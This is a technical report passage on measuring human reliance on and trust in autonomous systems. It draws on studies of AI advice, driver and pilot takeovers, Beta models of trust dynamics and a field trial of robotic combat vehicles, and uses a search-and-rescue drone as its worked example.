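Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, can lead to contradictions. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A person accepts 83 of its right answers and eight of its ten wrong ones, and so gets 85 right. Eight of the person's 15 mistakes are AI errors that they accepted, which suggests over-reliance. But accepting everything would have given 90 correct answers, which suggests the person should have relied on the AI more.

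Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The search operator followed the software at 36 of the 70 spots where they disagreed (24 + 12), so her reliance level is 51 per cent. Her results can then be placed between two reference points:

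- The **rational baseline** is the better of always using one's own answer and always using the AI's. Alone, the operator is right at 140 spots and the software at 130, so the baseline is 140.
- The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the pictures and both answers, and always chooses the answer that is more likely to be right. It can be no higher than 170, because both answers are wrong at 30 spots.

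The difference, 30 spots, is the most that combining the two could add. The operator was right at 152 spots, so she gained 12 of the possible 30.

To explain the other 18, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that anyone could get at the same reliance level. To reach 170, the ideal decision-maker would follow the software at 30 of the 70 disputed spots, where it was right. Someone who follows it at 36 has to accept at least six wrong answers, so the best possible score is 164. The operator's shortfall then has two parts:

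- **Reliance loss**: (170 − 164) / 30 = 20 per cent. She followed the software somewhat too often.
- **Discrimination loss**: (164 − 152) / 30 = 40 per cent. She followed it at the wrong spots.

Most of her shortfall therefore comes from choosing the wrong spots, which advice to trust the software less would not address.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they caused over-reliance. People did rely on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept lowered it far more.

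In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. Testers can avoid this problem by calculating the baseline and benchmark from a small trial before recruiting all the participants.

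The benchmark of 170 is generous because it assumes that an operator can always tell from the pictures who is right. In forest, even the most skilled operator may not be able to. Guo and colleagues also describe a lower estimate, in which similar cases are grouped and the ideal decision-maker can only choose the best single answer for each group. Testers should report both, since a high benchmark makes an operator look worse than she is. The framework can also weight errors by how serious they are instead of counting correct answers, which would take the 9-to-1 ratio into account.

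### Do calibration and appropriate reliance measure the same thing?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way. A typical experiment varies how well the AI performs and counts how often people follow it. Some papers use this count to measure calibrated trust, and others use it to measure appropriate reliance.

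Early studies of trust calibration differed on whether it concerned trust or reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the first, by Bauhs and Cooke in 1994, defined it as the relation between a user's reliance and the system's reliability. In the same year, Lee and Moray defined it as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability. The difference matters because, in Bauhs and Cooke's study, information about the system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

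More recent data also suggest that self-reported reliance and observed reliance can't replace each other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, object to acceptance-based calibration scores for another reason, which is that they mix the person's choices with the AI's accuracy. An operator who accepts everything the search aircraft does would score 99 per cent in transit and 65 per cent in confirmation, although she behaves identically in both. They use the weight of advice instead, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate:

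Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the operator first estimates a 40 per cent chance that a person is present, the software estimates 80 and she settles on 70, the weight is 30 / 40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. In two experiments, a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples would want a second date. Showing them the real outcomes raised this weight more reliably than explaining the AI's predictions did, but neither improved accuracy much. The measure separates behaviour from the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether the operator should have followed the advice.

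Benk and Sokol are right about many experiments, but testers can avoid the problem by collecting data on supervisors' stated expectations separately from data on their actions. The search operator's 20-point gap comes from her stated expectations, and her 60 per cent over-reliance rate comes from her actions.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration requires someone to know the correct answer. They describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. A calibration score would count this as well-placed trust. They say Guo and colleagues' framework has the same limit, because it works only after someone has defined the options and the value of each outcome.

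This objection matters little for confirmation, because a person either is or isn't at the spot. It is much stronger for a choice such as whether to finish searching the forest or move to the next valley before dark. Even afterwards, nobody knows what the other choice would have led to, so testers have no right answers to compare with the operator's trust. Benk and Sokol propose judging how people reach such decisions instead of the outcome, but they offer no way to measure this. Testers can at least check whether the operator knew, when she decided, how much battery was left and which ground nobody had reviewed.

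## Following delegation and trust across mission phases

In a real mission, the operator's tiredness, understanding of the situation and opinion of the aircraft carry over from one phase to the next. Calculating a calibration gap for each phase doesn't account for this, because it treats the phases as separate tests.

Several things also change at once when the search aircraft reaches the search area. The operator stops watching a map and starts watching a camera feed. The stakes rise, because a bad detour in transit wastes minutes, while wrongly clearing a patch of ground can lead to the hiker's death. The aircraft switches from a task it does correctly 99 per cent of the time to one it does correctly only 80 per cent of the time. The operator has 20 seconds to object to a decision instead of two minutes to approve one, and if the link drops, the aircraft carries on without her. If her trust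 falls at this boundary, any of these changes could be the reason.

### What to record at each handover

For every handover, testers should record whether the operator or the software started it, whether the operator's belief about which of them was in control matched the software's control setting, how long the operator took to resume control, and how well she controlled the aircraft afterwards.

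It can be hard to tell who started a handover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another car. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on, typically only 0.08 seconds before it switched off. Many systems switch off because the driver brakes, so the order of events partly reflects the system's design. Testers should log separate times for the operator's first input and the software's change of mode.

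Conflict over control between a supervisor and an autonomous system can be fatal. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the 1994 crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya. The captain kept trying to force the nose down by hand while the autopilot, in the mode for abandoning a landing, trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled. In one of the report's simulator experiments, three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch fault and flew by hand without switching the autopilot off.

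The opposite mistake is to believe that the automation is still in control after it has stopped. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which the automation switched off without warning and 75 per cent of drivers could not keep the car in its lane. Testers can find both kinds of mistake by asking the operator at some phase boundaries whether she or the software is flying, and comparing her answer with the software's mode.

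### How long people take to resume control

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. The measure therefore shows when a driver starts to act, but not whether she understands the situation.

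Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zhang and others that found an average driver takeover time of 2.72 seconds across published studies. The studies' own averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but only the highest exceeded 8.7 seconds, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used the same data. These group averages hide the slowest individuals. Wang and Zhou report that Eriksson and Stanton found individual times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when drivers were under no time pressure.

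Pilots' times vary even more. Beringer and Harris put 29 pilots in a light-aircraft simulator and told them the study was about the routine use of autopilots. Each pilot met four faults, 13 to 15 minutes apart. In one, the autopilot rolled the aircraft past its intended angle at 6 degrees per second. In a second experiment, with 24 pilots, one fault rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second.

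| Situation | What the researchers timed | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published driving studies (Liang and colleagues) | Request to first input | 2.72 s | Study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Takeovers reported by four car makers (Liang and colleagues) | Takeover time | 1.14 s | Makers' averages from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| Autopilot roll, 6 degrees per second (Beringer and Harris) | Fault to switching the autopilot off | 16.5 s (median 8.5 s) | Pilots from 1.8 to 107.1 s |
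| Runaway roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second (Beringer and Harris) | Fault to first response | 3.2 s (median 3.1 s) | Pilots from 1.1 to 4.9 s |

The driving and flying figures aren't directly comparable, because the drivers in the first row mostly reacted to a request, while the pilots first had to notice that something was wrong. But in both fields a few people take far longer than the rest, and an allowance based on the average would be too short for them. In the slower roll fault, even an allowance of 13 seconds, about one and a half times the median, would have been long enough for only 69 per cent of the pilots to switch the autopilot off.

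Testers should therefore set the allowance from a high percentile, such as the time within which 95 per cent of operators respond. Estimating that percentile requires many operators, since the slowest 5 per cent of 29 pilots is only one or two people.

Takeover times also depend on which operators are counted. In the slower roll fault, the median for all 29 pilots was 8.5 seconds, so nine seconds covers little more than half of them. Beringer and Harris suggest that nine seconds would accommodate 90 per cent of their sample, but that is true only of the 18 pilots who switched the autopilot off as their first significant action. Ten of the others first overpowered the autopilot by hand, so they had responded earlier but left the fault running. For the slow pitch fault, Beringer and Harris excluded the three pilots who never diagnosed it from the average. An operator who never takes over has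 no takeover time, so testers should report the share of such failures next to the average.

People also generally take longer to respond when the system gives them more time, as Liang and colleagues report for drivers. Times measured with a one-minute allowance therefore can't show how fast the same operators would respond if they had ten seconds. More time improves the takeover up to a point, but drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting the takeover time for each situation and adding a buffer. For the search aircraft, this would mean allowing more time when the operator is busy studying a picture.

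Training also affects how quickly supervisors react to surprises. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) describes research in which 16 airline and test pilots faced unreliable airspeed readings in an Airbus A320 simulator. The test pilots took an average of 23 seconds to react, and the airline pilots took 43. A programme that tries out its handovers only on test pilots will probably allow other supervisors too little time to react.

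### Control after the takeover

Drivers can take over quickly and still do it badly. Wang and Zhou measured what happened after takeovers by time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

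This doesn't show that the drivers made the situation worse. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only once the driver is braking harder than the car ahead by more than *c*² / *s*. For a 25-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second, that threshold is 1 metre per second squared. At 10 metres per second it is four times as high, and the brakes take time to reach it. Wang and Zhou also selected these cases because the gap was still closing. Among all the takeovers they could compare, the figure was 62.5 per cent.

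Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the conflicts lasted. In the closing cases, half were over within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five. In some recordings, tracking of the car ahead stopped before the conflict ended. Instead of discarding these cases, they used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each conflict as unresolved for as long as the car was tracked. The method assumes that these conflicts would have continued like the others, which may be wrong if the conflict itself caused the tracking to stop.

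For equal periods before and after each handover, testers could compare the search aircraft's distance from its search line, its height above the trees and any commands the operator had to reverse. They could then check whether slower takeovers gave better control. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes driving research in which including an explanation with the request delayed the driver's response, but longer takeovers were associated with better driving. It concludes that an early alert, with time to absorb the explanation, usually helps. Drone operators are likely to need more time than drivers because they have more sources of information to take in.

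### How trust moves with experience

The operator's trust also changes between handovers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could run each controller automatically or by hand, and rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their manual control.

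In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. An operator's trust rating in one phase may therefore still reflect a fault in the previous phase. In the second experiment, Lee fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's stable bias towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

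Those percentages are high, but they include the operators' biases, so they don't show how much trust explains by itself. They do suggest that Ranes and colleagues found no link between trust and use among Army aviators because they did not combine trust with self-confidence. An operator who trusts the aircraft moderately may still fly by hand if she trusts her own flying more. A 1994 article by Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, also related trust and self-confidence to the use of automation, according to Mehrotra and colleagues.

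Operators may also be slow to hand a task back. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, and some kept to manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. A search operator who takes over in one phase may keep flying by hand in the next, even where the aircraft would do better on its own.

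One remedy is to tell operators how reliable the system is at the moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used an automated decision aid. They compared continually updated information about the system's confidence with a single figure for its overall reliability, and found that the updates can improve calibration, according to *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023). But a display only helps if operators look at it. Fukuchi and Yamada also cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people kept over-relying on a system despite a constantly visible reliability indicator, until an additional signal drew their attention. A change of phase would be a sensible moment for such a signal, because an old impression of the aircraft is most likely to be out of date then.

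### The Beta model of trust

Testers would like to know an operator's trust at every moment without asking her repeatedly. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate it from the system's successes and failures. They treat trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete) that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves confined to that range. Two parameters, α and β, set the curve's shape. *TIP* (2023), which extends the model to teams, describes them as the person's positive and negative experience. The model works as follows:

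1. α and β start at values that represent the operator's opinion before the first task.
2. Each success adds a fixed weight, *w<sub>s</sub>*, to α. Each failure adds another, *w<sub>f</sub>*, to β.
3. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution, α / (α + β).
4. Whenever the operator gives a rating, the program re-estimates her starting values and weights, using earlier operators' values as a guide.

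Suppose the search operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, a success has weight 1, and a failure has weight 3.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 8 / 13 = 0.62 |
| 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |

A single failure takes 12 successes to repair. In general, trust returns to its earlier level *T* after this many successes:

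(*w<sub>f</sub>* / *w<sub>s</sub>*) × *T* / (1 − *T*)

With the same weights, an operator whose trust was 0.90 would need 27 successes, because there is more to restore.

If the system's reliability *r* stays constant, predicted trust eventually settles at:

*r w<sub>s</sub>* / (*r w<sub>s</sub>* + (1 − *r*) *w<sub>f</sub>*)

For the confirmation software, which is right 65 per cent of the time, this gives a settled trust level of 0.38. If the operator notices only 15 of every 35 errors and counts the other 20 as successes, her trust settles at 0.65 instead.

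### What the model predicts well and badly

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats, and rated their trust after every trial. The drones' alerts were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. For each person, the researchers took starting estimates from the other 38, then gave the model the person's first ten ratings and only one in every ten after that.

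The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo. The comparison favours the Beta model somewhat, because Guo and Yang removed variables such as the person's own interventions from the other two models so that all three used the same data. They also don't report the error from using each person's last rating as the prediction. That might have worked well, since most people's ratings settled down after the early trials.

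Asking for ratings more often reduced the error, from 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials to 0.059 with one every two. For a fairly stable system, then, testers lose only a little accuracy by asking less often.

The model fits some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust adjusted to the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging, and "disbelievers" reported little trust throughout. A programme that used the model to decide when to warn an operator would often predict an oscillator's trust incorrectly.

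Changing phases cause a more basic problem, because the model assumes constant reliability. Suppose the operator again starts with α = 8 and β = 2 and watches the aircraft complete 99 of 100 transit legs. This raises α to 107 and β to 5, for a predicted trust of 0.96. If the software then gets 13 of 20 spots right in confirmation, her predicted trust falls only to 0.82, because the transit successes still outweigh the new errors. A model that started afresh at 8 and 2 for the new task would predict 0.48. Comparing her actual ratings with the two predictions would show how much of her trust in the flying carries over to the picture analysis.

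The order of events has no effect on the model's final figure either. In the worked example, if the 12 successes come first, predicted trust rises to 0.91 and the failure then lowers it to 0.80, the same value as before. But her average trust over the mission is lower if the failure comes early, and the early failure also causes a bigger drop (0.18 instead of 0.11). Guo and Yang say that the timing of errors affects trust, citing a robot experiment by Desai and colleagues (2013). Testers can look for such effects by giving one group the failures early and another group the same failures late, then comparing both the whole trust curve and the final rating. If the final ratings differ, timing has an effect that the simple model doesn't capture.

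Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues designed two experiments in which people identified the dominant colour in a display with the help of recommendations that became more or less reliable over 300 trials. These data are a better test for a phased mission than the drone data. But answers in a colour task can be marked right or wrong immediately, as Guo and Yang's model requires, whereas a search operator may not learn for days that the aircraft missed someone. The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether the aircraft strayed from its route or overlooked the hiker.

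The *TIP* model adds what people learn from each other, assuming that they report their trust truthfully. Such learning would matter if one operator handed the aircraft to another between phases, because the second might already have a firm opinion of a system she had never used.

### When phases always come in the same order

The aircraft has to search before it can return, so its operator always rates her trust in the return phase after she has seen its mistakes in search and confirmation, and when she is most tired. If her rating is low, testers can't tell whether she distrusts the landing software or is still reacting to the earlier mistakes. Researchers shuffle unrelated tasks to avoid this problem, but the phases of a mission only make sense in order.

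Testers could start some trials mid-mission to remove the operators' earlier experience with the aircraft. One group would take over an aircraft already circling a spot, with a map and a short briefing, while another group would fly the whole mission. If both groups see the same pictures and recommendations, any difference between their ratings during confirmation comes from what happened earlier. Starting mid-mission also saves flying time. But besides not having seen the aircraft's mistakes, the mid-mission group is fresher and knows the ground only from the briefing. The comparison measures the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much any single fault affected trust.

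**Placing the same fault in different phases for different groups** answers that question better. Beringer and Harris did this with one of their autopilot faults, a runaway upward pitch trim. About half of the pilots met it while climbing and half on an instrument approach. Certification tests allow pilots three seconds to react after noticing a fault en route but only one second on approach, on the theory that pilots watch the instruments more closely there. Average response times did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Beringer and Harris suggested dropping the separate rule.

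The data don't fully support that suggestion. With usable data from 25 pilots in two groups, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was larger than one standard deviation. But the design was sound, and better than the one used for the other faults in the same experiment. All the pilots met the slow roll fault in descent and the slow pitch fault in level flight, so a difference between those two could be due to either the fault or the flight phase.

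Testers could use the same method for trust. Suppose three groups of operators fly the search mission, and the aircraft strays from its course in transit for one group, in search for another, and never for the third. These are their invented average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Group | Transit | Search | Confirmation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Fault in transit | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
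| Fault in search | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Comparing the groups down a column of this table shows the carry-over from a fault to later phases. In the return phase, the group with the fault in search gives ratings 0.8 lower than the group without a fault, although both saw the aircraft fly home equally well. Comparisons along a row are less useful because they mix the effects of the phase, the fault and the passing of time. Even the group with no fault has lower trust in confirmation than in transit.

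The drawback is that with only ten operators in each group, and ratings that vary as much as in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment (a standard deviation of 1.3), testers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 points or more. They can detect smaller differences by comparing how much each operator's rating changes from its level before take-off. If this halves the standard deviation, the smallest difference they can reliably detect also halves, to about 0.8 points.

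**Fitting a statistical model** to all the ratings uses the data more fully. A simple version is:

rating = average + effect of the phase + *b* × recent reliability + effect of the operator + error

The operator effect accounts for people who rate everything high or low. The model should also include the previous rating or the time since the last fault, because trust carries over. But no model can separate causes that always occur together. If the aircraft is always 99 per cent reliable in transit and 65 per cent in confirmation, and average trust ratings are 5.5 and 4.5, the one-point difference could come entirely from the phase or entirely from the reliability.

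Testers have to vary reliability within a phase to separate its effect on trust from that of the phase itself. Suppose they raise the reliability of the recommendations from 65 to 90 per cent in half of the confirmation trials, and the average trust rating in those trials rises from 4.5 to 5.2. That is an increase of 0.7 points for 25 percentage points of reliability. If the relationship is linear, the full difference of 34 percentage points between the phases explains about 0.95 of the one-point gap in trust, and the phase itself accounts for almost none of that gap.

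The statistical model helps analyse a good design but can't replace one. If a programme can use only one remedy, varying the phase in which the fault occurs is usually the best choice, because operators still fly the whole mission in its natural order. Starting runs mid-mission is more useful for studying rare or expensive phases and for checking a handover many times in a day.

### Reporting delegation by phase

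Testers can report what the operator delegated in the same way, phase by phase. They need a list of the tasks that she was free to delegate or keep, since tasks that the delegation table assigns to one side say nothing about her choices. They then report the share she delegated, the share of those that she took back, and what both figures should have been. In this invented example, there were 50 tasks of each kind:

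| Phase and task | Delegated | Should have been delegated | Taken back | Should have been taken back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit: flying a leg | 35 (70%) | 48 (96%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Search: steering along a strip | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Confirmation: aiming the camera | 44 (88%) | 46 (92%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 6 of 44 (14%) |
| Return: landing | 45 (90%) | 49 (98%) | 4 of 45 (9%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |

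In transit, the operator keeps too many legs for herself and takes back others for no good reason. In search, she delegates the right number of strips, 40 of 50, but some may be the wrong ones. Suppose she should have delegated only 32 of those 40. She then gave the aircraft eight strips that she should have flown herself, and flew eight that she should have delegated, so she chose wrongly for 16 of the 50. Testers therefore need to compare the choices task by task before adding them up.

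They also have to judge what she should have done, using only what she could have known at the time. If she delegates a landing in calm weather and a sudden gust damages the aircraft, her choice was still right. The standard should reflect how well she and the aircraft each do the task in those conditions, and how serious a failure would be. Two people should apply the standard independently, as they do when grading breaches.

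Fukuchi and Yamada scored delegation this way in a much simpler task. People had to read distorted letters in 60 images, and for each image they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it. The AI was right about half the time overall, but did much better on some kinds of image than others. The researchers counted how often people's choices matched what the AI could do.

They also used a second standard, the gap between the probability that a person delegates a task and the probability that the AI succeeds at it. This is less suitable for testers, because a gap of zero isn't always best. Suppose the aircraft succeeds at 65 per cent of tasks, the operator alone succeeds at 50 per cent, and she can't tell beforehand which ones the aircraft will get wrong. If she delegates 65 per cent of them, the gap is zero and the pair succeeds at about 60 per cent (0.65 × 65 + 0.35 × 50). If she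 delegates all of them, the gap is 35 points, but the pair succeeds at 65 per cent.

In Fukuchi and Yamada's task, people saw the AI's answer only when they delegated the image to it. Similarly, a search operator who flies every leg herself gets no new evidence of how well the aircraft would have flown them, so one bad experience in transit could keep her delegation rate low for months. Testers can check for this by reporting her delegation rate mission by mission and by having her watch the aircraft fly a few legs she would normally fly herself.

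## What simulations, field trials and records of use can show

Testers can use a simulator, a field exercise or the logs of ordinary missions to study how an operator delegates to the system, checks its work and takes over. The same score means different things in each setting, because the settings differ in what testers control, what the operator can lose and whether anyone knows the right answer.

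| Setting | Control over faults | What the operator can lose | Does anyone know the right answer? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Testers choose each fault and can repeat it exactly | Little beyond a score | Yes, because testers wrote the scenario | Dangerous or rare faults, and comparing designs |
| Field trial | Testers can inject only safe faults, and breakdowns add others | Equipment, reputation, sometimes safety | Partly, for targets that testers placed | Finding problems that nobody thought to simulate |
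| Records of use | None | Whatever the real work is for | Rarely | Habits that develop over months, and rare events |

### Simulation and its missing stakes

In a simulator, testers can cut the link to the search aircraft over the same patch of forest for every operator, and let the aircraft crash if the operator reacts too late. Scielzo and Lin could give F-16 pilots wrong recommendations about enemy radars only because the missiles were simulated.

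For the same reason, the pilots risked little, so their ratings may reflect an opinion of the system more than trust in it. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Operators may accept more errors because a mistake has no real consequences, or fewer because they know someone is testing them. A simulator is therefore better for comparing two displays than for estimating how many errors operators will accept in service.

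A simulator also contains only what its designers put in. If its forest looks less cluttered on the thermal camera than a real one, the detector will make fewer mistakes in the simulator than on a mission, and operators who train there will learn to expect too much of it.

#### Combining live and simulated parts

Testers can recover some realism by mixing real and artificial parts in one test. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Live parts are real systems and places. Virtual parts are simulated systems or environments, often with a real person at the controls. Constructive parts are computer models that run in an artificial environment and make large scenarios affordable.

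A test of the search aircraft could use all three. The aircraft flies over a real moor (live), the operator handles a second, simulated aircraft from the same console (virtual), and a program generates the radio traffic and movements of several ground teams (constructive). The operator experiences a real aircraft's delays and picture quality, along with a workload that would be expensive to stage entirely live.

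The guidebook advises testers to start with mostly constructive parts and add virtual and live ones as the system matures. It gives a similar progression for the aircraft that carries the software, from a simulated physics model to a small drone, then a converted fighter such as the X-62A, and finally the intended aircraft. It also warns that the parts are hard to connect and that simulations may not match reality closely enough. Pentagon policy requires each simulation to be accredited for a specific use, and one that predicts fuel consumption well may still be useless for measuring trust.

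Testers can check whether simulator results hold in the field by running the same scenarios in both. If operators take over about as quickly and reject about as many bad recommendations in the field as in the simulator, testers have some reason to believe the simulator's results for faults too dangerous to try live. This is still an extrapolation, because real stakes matter most when faults are dangerous.

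Analysis on paper can also make live tests safer. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA, the hazard analysis method, to a drone controlled by a neural network. The drone had already passed its mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and software, and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

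#### Twelve operators with 50 trials each

Once a simulator exists, each extra trial costs little, so testers often run many trials with few people. Suppose 12 operators each receive 50 wrong recommendations, mixed in with right ones, and together reject 420 of the 600 wrong recommendations, or 70 per cent. If the 600 decisions were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way.

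But they come from only 12 people, and a careful operator is careful 50 times. If operators' individual rejection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance of the average is:

0.15² / 12 + 0.1875 / 600 ≈ 0.0022

The first term comes from differences between operators, and the second from chance within each operator's trials (0.1875 is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.15²). The square root of their sum is about 4.7 points, which gives a margin of about 10 points for a sample of 12 operators. The likely range is 60 to 80 per cent. The 600 decisions carry about as much information as 96 independent ones.

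Adding trials barely helps, because it shrinks only the second term:

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 600 | ±10.3 points |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | ±9.9 points |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±9.5 points |
| 24 | 25 | 600 | ±7.3 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | ±5.2 points |

Testers who can run 600 trials should therefore usually spread them over as many operators as they can recruit. If each operator tries both of two displays, though, the value of adding operators depends on how much the benefit of the better display varies from person to person. Testers also need many trials per person if they want to score individuals, for example to decide who needs more training.

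A small group can also miss a dangerous habit. If one operator in ten never opens the recordings made during a link loss, a group of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including no such operator (0.9<sup>12</sup>). Testers need 29 operators for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

### Field trials

#### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first phase of the US Army's Soldier Operational Experiment, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The exercise tested armed robotic vehicles that soldiers command from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Four soldiers trained to crew two of these control vehicles, and eight trained as the robots' operators and gunners. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition.

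Experienced evaluators scored four robot crews on seven engagements each. A qualifying score is 70 to 100 points.

| Crew | Engagements with a qualifying score | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |

(The paper lists 684 for crew 3, but the separate scores and the average both fit 689.) Crew 7, the least experienced, was slow to identify targets and to fire. Overall, the crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements, which looks like good teamwork between soldiers and robots.

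The soldiers' ratings were much less favourable. They rated their trust in the systems meant to support situation awareness, such as all-round cameras, from 0 to 100. The robot crews also rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Everyone answered 13 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about operating the robot and its technology during the firing.

| Role | Trust in cameras and similar systems (0–100) | Robot is trustworthy (1–7) | Gunnery questions (1–5) |
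|---|---|---|---|
| Control vehicle operator | 52.3 | – | 2.15 |
| Control vehicle gunner | 42.9 | – | 2.66 |
| Robot operator | 25.9 | 1.57 | 2.97 |
| Robot gunner | 50.6 | 3.50 | 3.34 |

In discussions after the exercise, soldiers said they were unsure whether the systems were safe and reliable. The displays had technical faults, the systems didn't always show clearly what had gone wrong, and the robots could drive only slowly in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training.

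If crews drove the robots manually, a good gunnery score shows that they could shoot well with a remote-controlled vehicle, but not that they worked well with the robots' autonomy. A tester who saw only the scores could have concluded that the team was ready.

The low ratings are harder to judge because Brewer and colleagues' paper reports no reliability figures for the cameras or the autonomous driving. The paper describes some soldiers' trust as less than optimal, but if the equipment failed often, their trust may have been well calibrated, and raising it would have been a mistake.

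The differences between roles are also uncertain. Robot operators trusted the cameras about 25 points less than robot gunners did, but the standard deviations were above 30. With about four people in each role, the standard error of that difference is also about 25 points. The robot's averages suggest at least 13 ratings from crews of only eight people in total. Some soldiers therefore probably answered more than once, and repeated answers don't make up for having so few people.

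The gunners in the exercise rated the robot's autonomous capability at an average of only 2.00 out of 7, although they never used its autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion, an effect that a simulation with one operator would not show. If so, testers who treat each crew member's rating as an independent judgement will overestimate how much evidence they have.

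The researchers also ran transcripts of four firing runs through software that counts types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6 to 8 per cent of the words in most runs, but about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring run. The researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a team is working. With only four runs, it is equally possible that a crew that finds fewer targets has less to talk about.

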